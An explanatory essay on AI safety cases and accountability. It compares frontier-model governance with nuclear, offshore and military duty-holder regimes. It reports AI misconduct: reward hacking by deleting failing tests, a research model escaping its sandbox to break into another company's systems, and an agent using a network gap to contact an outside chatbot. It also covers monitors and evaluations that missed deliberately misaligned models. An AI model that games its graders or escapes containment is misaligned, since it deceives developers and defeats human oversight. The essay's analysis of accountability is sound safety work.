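# Who answers for an AI safety case when no one fully understands the model

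## Safety cases, the people who sign them, and how frontier models are built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and aircraft write safety cases, and in parts of British industry it is illegal to operate without one. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have begun to work towards them too. A safety case carries the names of the person who wrote it, the person who checked it and the manager who relied on it to approve the work. This assumes that those people, between them, understand what they are approving. That assumption is questionable for a frontier model, because its developers cannot fully explain how it works and AI systems now do much of the work of building it.

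### Claim, argument and evidence

Much of the writing on AI safety cases borrows its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote the Ministry's requirement for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Because the case must be comprehensible, an argument that nobody can follow fails the definition even if its conclusion is true.

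A very small piece of a nuclear safety case might run like this:

- Claim: the fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in, during normal running and during the faults one should expect.
- Argument: the metal casing around the fuel fails only above a known temperature, and the reactor shuts itself down well before reaching it.
- Evidence: furnace tests on casing samples, calculations of fuel temperature in each fault, and records of shutdown tests.

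The claim paraphrases a sample in *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The other two lines are simplified inventions. They show why the argument needs its own line. If the furnace tests used new casing but the reactor keeps its casing in service for years, the claim may be false even though the evidence is true. Safety engineers call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater, and the writer must either answer it or openly accept it as remaining doubt.

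*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case for a public chatbot might contain. The top claim is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from capability tests and reports by outside experts who attacked the model. The case holds only for a particular kind of public access, and it expires once the model has improved by more than a set margin. Buhl and colleagues meant this as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be sufficient. They do insist that a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

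### Why Britain made operators argue for their own safety

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry adopted them later, in response to the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental, set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform, and 167 men died.

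The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the House of Commons that his department had regularly inspected Piper Alpha, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that senior managers had been "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained". He also thought the regulator had put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety.

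Cullen also objected to the style of the rules. The Independent reported his view that narrowly prescriptive regulation had held back offshore safety by "many years". Under such a system, according to the trade publication OE Digital, an operator can satisfy the letter of the regulations and then stop. For example, a platform can have every fire pump the rules require and still have no water during a fire. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition in the same Commons debate, said that Piper Alpha's automatic fire pumps were on manual control that night. People who work for the operator are best placed to notice such a problem.

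Cullen therefore shifted the burden to the operator, who under the first of his 106 recommendations would have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reproduces the recommendation. The operator would have to show that its safety management was adequate, that it had major hazards under control, and that people on board had a refuge and a way off. Some detailed rules would remain, but new regulations would mainly set goals and leave the operator to argue that it had met them. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

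The Executive reported evidence that its safety case regime had substantially reduced risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But it was judging its own regime, whose effect is hard to separate from that of the shock of the fire. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

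Managers in the offshore survey said that outside contractors often did the quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how many people they would kill, mainly because the company lacked the expertise or the resources. Even in the early 1990s, an operator could own a safety case containing numbers that its own staff could not have produced. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has decayed completely into a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

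### Who does what in a nuclear safety case

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains. ONR's *LC 14*, an inspection guide named after the licence condition it covers, describes how a company should produce one. Suppose a power station wants to replace a cooling pump with a new type.

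A member of the station's staff or a contractor writes the safety case for the new pump. The company assigns the case a category, which determines how much checking it gets. The category depends on the harm that could follow if the job were badly conceived or badly done, not on the low risk the author hopes to demonstrate. Otherwise, a mistaken author could avoid scrutiny by arguing that the risk was low.

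A peer reviewer then checks that the author has identified the hazards properly, made acceptable assumptions and used recognised methods. If the category is high, the case may also need an independent nuclear safety assessment by people outside both the group that wrote the case and the group that runs the plant. After that it goes to the company's nuclear safety committee for advice. Finally, a suitably senior manager must approve the case before anyone starts work on the pump.

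The licensee, the company that holds the licence, is the duty holder. A duty holder is the person or organisation that owns a risk, must keep it acceptable, and cannot pass that accountability to anyone else. A station may give one employee the title of safety case owner, but ONR, the regulator, is explicit that the legal responsibility stays with the duty holder. ONR does not own the safety case or the risk, but it inspects the company's arrangements, can call for the documents, and assesses cases where it sees reason to. The company also needs ONR's permission before taking some steps.

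A signatory is anyone whose signature or recorded approval is needed before work may go ahead. The pump's safety case has several, and the duty holder is one of them. Everyone in these roles, including contractors, must be a "suitably qualified and experienced person" (SQEP), the British term for someone shown to be competent for a safety-related role.

In its guidance, ONR also expects those who own a safety case to understand the case, its standards and assumptions, and the limits it sets on operation, and to have the technical ability to judge and act on work that others produced. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* adds that the licensee must be able to demonstrate sufficient knowledge of the plant's design. A full nuclear safety case runs to many documents, and in practice different people know different parts of it.

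### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights in stages. Developers vary the details and keep many of them private, but the outline is common knowledge.

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining. The weights begin as random numbers. Software feeds the network a passage of text, the network predicts the next fragment of a word, and the software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The software repeats this across an enormous body of text. The hypothetical system in Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a trillion weights and takes 10^26 arithmetic operations to pretrain on text from the web.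 A pretrained model can continue almost any document and has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. In an early form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflected which answers people preferred. Developers now also use training environments, which are simulated workspaces containing a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. If the model tries eight times and two attempts pass the program's tests, training shifts the weights so that the model behaves more as it did in those two.

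The grader is whatever produces the score. It can be a set of software tests, a person, or another AI model that marks the answer against a list of criteria. The model learns what the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Suppose one of the two successful attempts "passed" because the model deleted the failing test. A grader that only counts failures will reward the deletion, and the model will learn to delete tests. This is usually called reward hacking. Developers use AI to look for such flaws. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 卜 mentions AI agents that identify and repair defective training environments.

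Developers also train new models on practice problems, worked solutions and sample conversations written by existing models. A fault in one model can reach later models through this data, or through its use as a grader. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) gives data generation and grading as its two examples of downstream uses that a developer should be able to trace if a model proves misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend.

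A model's training pipeline is the data, code, training environments, grading methods and sequence of steps that produce it. Feakins and colleagues use aircraft engines to explain why a signatory should care about the pipeline even though the finished model can be tested. Engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they took throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and tests are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying on the fact that a finished model showed no bad behaviour under test. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. A safety case that covers a training run has to persuade someone before there is a finished model to test.

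### Why a person may not follow it

The claim that "nobody understands" these models can mean at least three different things. The deleted test helps to distinguish them.

One reason no one fully understands the model is that the trained network is opaque. Anyone at the developer with access can print out the weights, but no one could tell from the printout that the model has a habit of deleting tests. Researchers can trace some of the mechanisms inside a network, but their picture remains partial. Even someone who had picked every training document and written all the training code would have the same problem. This is an old complaint about neural networks, but the problem is not unique to AI. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the basis of trial results without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

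Another reason no one fully understands a frontier model is the size of the project that builds it. Even if anyone could easily understand the network itself, its training pipeline would still involve many teams, a great many environments and far more code than one person could read. An engineer on one team might know that the bug-fixing grader is weak, but the manager who approves the run may never have met her. Reactors and airliners pose the same difficulty, and the nuclear roles exist largely to deal with it. They divide the safety case into parts, with a competent person responsible for each part and others checking how the parts fit together. This can work as long as someone understands each part and the person who signs the case can find out who that is.

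The last is that AI systems made many of the choices. Here an AI agent, not an engineer, wrote the weak grader one night, along with several hundred others, and a person approved the batch after reading a sample. The manager can look for someone who knew about the flaw, but no one did. She can ask the agent or another model to explain the grader, and the answer may be clear and even correct, but someone has to be able to tell whether it is correct.

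Only this last one is new. Engineers have let software make small choices for decades. Compilers, for instance, decide how a program will use a chip's memory, but people wrote the compiler's specification and can test the compiler against it. An agent told to fix defective environments has to decide for itself what counts as a defect. The nuclear roles presuppose that, for each part of the design, some person knows, or once knew, why it is the way it is. That is probably false for a growing share of a frontier model's pipeline.

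AI developers are now starting to adopt safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already referred to them in their safety frameworks, the companies' published plans for managing severe risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it is still building towards. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an assessment for the AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a robust argument that a frontier system is safe.

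Someone will still approve these documents. At a nuclear station, the name on the approval is supposed to show that a competent person followed the argument, could have refused, and will answer for the decision. If neither the person who signs for a frontier model nor any colleague could follow how it was built, does the signature still mean anything?

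## The duty holder: who owns the risk and can stop the work

Unlike the other signatories, the duty holder has duties that continue after signing, for as long as the work lasts. The first question is whether AI developers have such a person, and the next is how much that person must understand about a frontier model.

### Five conditions

The five conditions below combine what ONR expects of nuclear licensees with what the UK Ministry of Defence requires of the officers who answer for military aircraft. Neither body lists them in quite this form. Suppose that a vice president of research at an AI developer wants to train a new model for six weeks. She is the duty holder for the training run if:

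- She owns the activity. The run is hers: she decides what it is for, when it starts and who works on it.
- She has the information. If an engineer finds a hole in the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment that is supposed to contain the model, the news reaches her in time to act on it.
- She has the resources. She can put ten engineers on the repair and accept a two-week delay without asking permission from someone who only cares about the launch date.
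- She can stop the work. She can halt the run tonight, and nobody can restart it over her objection unless they openly take over the risk.
- She cannot delegate the accountability. She may ask a deputy to watch the run, but if the deputy sleeps through an alarm, she still has to answer for it.

Someone who meets only the last condition takes the blame but can't stop the work, while someone who meets only the fourth can stop it but has no particular reason to.

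A company can be a duty holder, as the nuclear licensee is. But a company meets most of these conditions almost automatically, because it is responsible for what its staff do and can stop their work. The useful question is therefore who inside the company meets them.

If an alarm goes off in week four of a training run, the duty holder has to decide that night what to do. The author of the safety case finished weeks ago, though someone may ask him to revise it. The approver agreed that the run could start and has since turned to other approvals. The risk committee will have advice, but not until its next meeting. The regulator, if there is one, can forbid the run but does not operate the computers. The approver and the duty holder are often the same manager, which is fine as long as she knows that her job as duty holder continues after she signs the approval.

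### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the disaster for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

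The safety case relied on a log of hazards, meaning the ways the aircraft might kill someone. For each hazard, analysts were supposed to work out how bad and how likely it was, and close it by showing the risk was acceptable. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract from the Review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around a duct that carried very hot air from the engines, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the Ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job and that they could sign it off.

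Haddon-Cave concluded that QinetiQ had endorsed the Nimrod safety case without properly checking it. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his list of common faults in safety cases, which includes writing them to confirm that a platform is safe, and auditing the process that produced the document without examining the document. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE Systems' reply that nobody would ever determine the cause of the accident for certain. Even if that is right, the safety case left a catastrophic fire hazard without a proper assessment.

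A different party roughly met each of the five conditions for owning that hazard. BAE Systems had the information, since its analysts knew what they had left open. The Ministry's team accepted the safety case. The Royal Air Force flew the aircraft and could have grounded it. People further up controlled the money, and Haddon-Cave thought that financial pressure and cuts had led to a series of reorganisations that made it harder for the team to do its job.

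Delegation made this worse. Wing Commander Michael Eagles was supposed to be in charge of producing the safety case, but he handed the project "wholesale" to a civilian colleague, Frank Walsh, who was too inexperienced to manage it (findings summarised in The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*). Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, of whom five worked for the Ministry, three for BAE Systems and two for QinetiQ (BBC News, *Nimrod report individuals named*, 2009).

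The ten people named over the safety case may have done their jobs badly, or the job of owning the risk may have belonged to no one in particular, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Haddon-Cave's findings support both explanations, since he blamed organisations and cuts as well as people. The remedy for the first problem is better people, but the Ministry also addressed the second by changing the job.

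### Named duty holders in British military aviation

The UK Ministry of Defence's current rule, *RA 1020*, creates a chain of duty holders for each of the armed services. The head of the service is at the top and holds the role automatically. The head appoints two-star officers by name, and each of them owns the safety cases for particular types of aircraft. More junior duty holders, usually the commanders of air stations, sit below them.

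Before an officer becomes a duty holder, the service has to argue from evidence that the officer is competent, the military aviation regulator has to endorse the appointment, and the officer has to formally accept the responsibilities. The officer must have experience of supervising flying, a requirement the Ministry traces directly to Haddon-Cave. Once appointed, duty holders are "personally legally responsible" for the safe operation of their aircraft.

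They also get powers to go with the responsibility. If a duty holder cannot show that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, routine flying has to stop. The two-star officers should have "all the levers necessary" to manage the risk. If one of them asks for money to replace an ageing duct and headquarters refuses, a named officer of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for the refusal in writing. The duty holder still does not have to accept the risk, so the aircraft may stay on the ground.

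In war, an operational commander can overrule the duty holder if they decide that a mission justifies flying outside the duty holder's limits. The commander then owns the risk, has to justify the decision, and should normally return to the limits within 72 hours.

The UK Ministry of Defence has also had to narrow the duty holder's role. Holding an officer accountable for a design she can neither inspect nor change does not make the aircraft safer. The Ministry's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) explains that duty holders answer more for safe operation than for airworthiness or maintenance whose standards they have no authority over. In 2017 the Ministry clarified that a separate official, the Type Airworthiness Authority, answers for the soundness of the aircraft's design.

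A two-star officer does not understand every part of an aircraft, and the Ministry does not expect her to. Engineers advise her, and someone else answers personally for the design. This arrangement depends on having someone who can answer for the design, which is much less certain for a frontier model.

### What OpenAI changed after the July escape

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI research model bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had e-mailed top executives to warn them about the company's security. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed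 to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the newspaper's account is right, people with the power to stop the work had been warned, and nothing obliged any of them to act.

On 28 September OpenAI published its initial guidelines on safety cases for training. They say a developer should write a structured safety argument before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The argument should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors watch it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the argument. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

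The senior leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews, as IT之家 also reports. After approval, the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run should take effect. OpenAI was still putting all this into practice when it published the guidelines.

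The dissent report improves on the Nimrod arrangements because its author's job is to find fault, whereas QinetiQ could get through the process by agreeing. The leader in charge of the run comes closest to being the duty holder, because she owns the activity, receives the dissent report, can refuse to go ahead and has to answer for the result. The writer of the dissent report does not own the risk, and neither does the head of safety merely by holding a veto.

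The company holds her accountable in a private performance review, though, where it can weigh her safety record against everything else it wants from her. If she ships a strong model two months early with one unresolved safety complaint against her, her review may still be excellent.

OpenAI revised its account of these controls in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the arrangements in detail. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, may check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

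The larger change is that a central system called the Control Room can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It does this through the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into her own program. If the Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models also stops.

On 20 September, an AI agent working on a training task found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The work stopped two and a half hours after that. A 35-second switch would have saved little of that time if most of the delay was spent deciding whether to press it. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. In less clear-cut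 cases, someone has to decide whether to stop the work, and has to know that the decision is theirs.

### Who that someone is

OpenAI has several possible duty holders. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release, and California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure (Fortune, 2025). But the committee does not run the training. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the restructuring, points out that employees made many of the decisions around the July incident and argues that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for them. That would make the nonprofit the duty holder, which is plausible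 but does not settle who would respond to an emergency at night.

These posts have not been stable. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the strategy and execution of that policy (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It filled the post in February 2026, but by August it had dissolved the preparedness team and spread the work among other groups, according to Goryachev (2026), relaying the Financial Times. The evaluations continue. The British military requires a review of the whole safety case whenever responsibility for it passes to someone else, because concerns are easily lost in the handover.

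OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. One of them had co-led its safety cases programme. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that all three hold oversight responsibility for safety. On that account, oversight is split among three bodies, but this doesn't prove that nobody owns the risk, because overseeing a risk is different from owning it.

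Other developers divide the work differently. In its 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the AI evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks and compared their accountability practices, among other things.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave one employee the title of Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves training and deployment decisions, monitors whether the policy has enough resources, and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. This is the published AI role closest to a British military duty holder. But the officer's job is to ensure that the company follows its policy, and a training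 run can comply with a policy and still be dangerous.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind writes a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. It sends the plan for approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, which is led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. A council can refuse a plan, but it is less clear which of its members would have to answer for approving a bad one.

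| Role | Owns the activity | Has the information | Has the resources | Can stop the work | Keeps the accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British military duty holder (two-star) | Yes | Advisers and a live safety case | "All the levers", in principle | Yes, for routine flying | Personally, in law |
| OpenAI leader in charge of a run | Yes | Safety argument and dissent report | Probably | Yes, by veto | In a performance review |
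| OpenAI head of safety | No | The same documents | Unclear | Yes, by veto | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly | Capability and safeguard assessments | Oversees them | Yes, with the chief executive | To the company |
| Google DeepMind's councils | No | Response plans | Unclear | Can refuse a plan | Shared among members |

The AI entries describe published policies, which may differ from practice. Every developer in the table has someone who can refuse approval, but the last column shows that none of these policies makes a person legally answerable for granting it.

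Whether to stop also depends on which company is deciding. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training because of the risks it saw in its next model, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but each was judging a risk that it would also profit from taking.

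### What the law requires

If companies have not made a person answerable, legislators could. So far they have mostly chosen the company.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the idea of a duty holder. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its July 2025 chapter on safety and security, signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. The chapter separates owning a risk from overseeing it, monitoring it and checking the controls. One accepted way to comply is to make executives such as the head of research the owners of the risks their work creates, and to have a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor those risks. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These provisions meet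 three of the five conditions, or four assuming a head of research can stop research. Under the Act, however, penalties fall on the company, which the Commission can fine up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides what that governance is. It can comply in full without naming a duty holder, as long as it never said it would name one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer. California may yet add some detail, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that its choices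 in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it set no penalty for those people. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The developer is liable for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

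In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies made voluntary commitments. According to a Reuters report from December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A safety team may well include a duty holder, and an auditor could ask who it is. But the companies made the commitments, not individual duty holders, and no one faces a statutory fine for breaking them.

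OpenAI's compliance arrangements follow this pattern. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both the Californian law and the European Code. The responsible party is OpenAI Ireland Limited for European purposes and OpenAI OpCo LLC for California, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Both are companies, not individuals. Culpable officers may still be liable under general criminal law in some cases, but none of these four instruments adds a personal penalty for approving a dangerous model.

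There is a decent argument for leaving responsibility with the company. It can pay a far larger fine than any employee, and it can't avoid the fine by blaming a junior manager and carrying on as before. But a fine comes after the harm. Under the British military's rule, an officer who knows that she owns the risk checks the hazard log and asks about the open entries before any harm occurs.

### Whether several vetoes make one duty holder or none

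OpenAI's guidelines give at least three people a veto, which makes it more likely than with a single reviewer that someone will stop a run whose safety argument has a fatal flaw. Suppose each reviewer, working independently, has a 50% chance of spotting the flaw and stopping the run. The chance that three reviewers all miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so they would stop the run 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one reviewer.

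But the reviewers may not work that hard if each knows that two others are looking. If each reviewer's chance of spotting the flaw drops to about 21%, the three together do no better than the one conscientious reviewer did alone, since 1 − 0.79³ is roughly a half. They are also not fully independent, because all three read the same safety argument and the same dissent report. If both documents rest on a test that an AI system wrote and nobody understood, adding a fourth and fifth reviewer would help very little.

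A head of research or research vice president can also be in charge of the run while holding one of the vetoes on it. She is unlikely to veto her own run, so in practice the check may come from the other two reviewers. They work for the same chief executive, who can replace them. Giving a post a veto also gives the company a reason to fill it with someone who will rarely use it, and that person might stop fewer bad runs than a sharp critic who could only persuade.

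More fundamentally, a veto allows its holder to stop the run but does not oblige her to. If she lets the run go ahead, she has only declined to use a power, as have the others. The duty holder must stop the run if she cannot show that the risk is acceptable, and she cannot defend letting it go ahead by saying that two colleagues were content. Giving three people a veto therefore does not by itself make any of them the duty holder, even if the vetoes prevent many bad runs.

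Other people's vetoes can work well alongside a single duty holder. A developer could name the leader in charge of each run as its duty holder, in writing, before the run starts, and keep the other vetoes in case she is too optimistic. Anyone who overruled her decision to stop would take on the risk in their own name, as an operational commander does. OpenAI's guidelines would perhaps need only one more sentence to set this up.

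The duty holder would then have the authority, the budget and the power to stop the work. She would also receive a safety argument about a training pipeline built largely by AI systems, but receiving it would not be enough to meet the condition that she "has the information".

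## What a signatory would have to understand

Someone can know a great deal about a model and still be unable to judge whether it is safe, because there are several separate things to know. Each of these five people understands one of them and none of the others:

- How the developer built the model. An engineer designed the training pipeline and left for a rival on the day the run began. She can say which data went in and which graders marked the work, but she has never seen the finished model.
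- How the model works inside. A university researcher receives a copy of the weights with no documentation. She finds the mechanism that makes the model delete failing tests, but she can't say what training put it there or how often it operates in real use.
- How the model behaves. A programmer has used the model every day for a year and can predict when it will cut corners. He has no idea why it does.
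- How the safety argument runs. A nuclear engineer reads the safety case and sees that everything depends on one claim, that monitors catch 99% of escape attempts. He cannot tell whether they do.
- What the decision commits the organisation to. The company's lawyer knows that approval will give the model access to the systems of 3,000 customers, and that their contracts make it expensive to withdraw. She could not tell the model from its predecessor.

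*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject slightly differently, into the decision, its framing, the safety justification and the system in its setting.

A signatory has to understand the safety argument and the commitment herself, because she is approving both. She can rely on colleagues for much of the rest, but she has to know which parts of it the argument needs. If the argument relies on tests of the model's behaviour, she needs some reason to think a dangerous model would have failed them.

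Such a reason can be hard to find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. The researchers knew which models were misaligned because they had trained them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific models, which can behave identically and still differ in structure. A scientist who has checked only a model's behaviour can therefore be right about its structure only by luck.

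### Elgin on what it takes to understand something

A signatory could also memorise the whole safety case without understanding it. The Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin has tried to explain what would be missing, in an account with four main parts.

The first is grasp. Elgin (2022) explains in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that to grasp something is to be able to manipulate it to serve one's ends. Suppose an engineer tells the vice president in charge of a training run that the sandbox now allows one outside connection. If the vice president grasps the safety case, she can work out for herself which of its claims may now be false.

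Her beliefs about the run should also be coherent, meaning they support one another. A safety case might claim in one chapter that the model is too weak to escape, and in another that it can do a month of security research unaided. Each chapter may cite respectable evidence, but someone who understood the case would notice that the claims do not fit together.

An account must be tethered to the facts as well as coherent. A well-made conspiracy theory is coherent too, as Elgin remarks in a summary of her book *True Enough* (2017). One tether is exemplification, her term for the relation between a sample and what it is a sample of. A swatch of cloth has a certain colour and also stands for that colour. A test result works the same way, so the signatory has to ask what it is a sample of. If a model passes 95% of its programming tasks partly by deleting tests, the result is a much better sample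 of getting tests to pass than of fixing bugs.

In Elgin's account, some of what a person relies on may be false. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. It assumes that the molecules do not attract one another, which is false for every real gas. At low pressure the attraction hardly matters, and leaving it out makes it easier to see how these quantities are related. A review of Elgin's *True Enough* gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as points. Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and considers them a permanent part of good science.

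Whether a falsehood is true enough depends on the purpose. "The model does whatever its grader rewards" is strictly false, because training shapes a network only roughly. It is true enough to explain why a model learned to delete tests, and might have let someone predict that behavior. But it would be a poor basis for predicting how the model will behave in a situation unlike any in its training.

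Some philosophers reject this part of the account. *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), a review in the journal *Mind*, argues that Elgin's main argument fails and that her view does not allow simple comparisons between better and worse understanding. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes a middle position, in which the central claims must be true and only the peripheral ones may be false. A signatory can probably work with this position. She may picture the network as simpler than it is, but if the case depends on the monitors covering everything the model does, that claim must be true.

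### Bloomfield on safety cases without understanding

Robin Bloomfield, a safety case specialist at City St George's, University of London, applies Elgin's ideas to safety cases in *Understanding* (April 2026). He generalises a principle of British nuclear regulation, that the people who decide should understand the risks well enough to decide validly and to accept accountability. Safety cases were meant to demonstrate that understanding, and Bloomfield argues that they are drifting away from it.

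A good safety case used to be reasonably good evidence that its author understood the system, because it was hard to write. Anyone who produced one for a cooling pump had probably worked out how the pump could fail. If an AI system can draft an equally fluent document in an afternoon, the document is no longer much evidence that any person has done that thinking.

Bloomfield borrows two ideas from other research to explain why nobody might notice. "Epistemic debt" builds up when people add working functions faster than they gain the understanding needed to correct them later. Under the "illusion of explanatory depth", people commonly believe they understand a mechanism, such as a zip, until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer who has read a clear, well-organised safety case may feel the same way about it, and ordinary approval procedures never require the reviewer to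 explain it.

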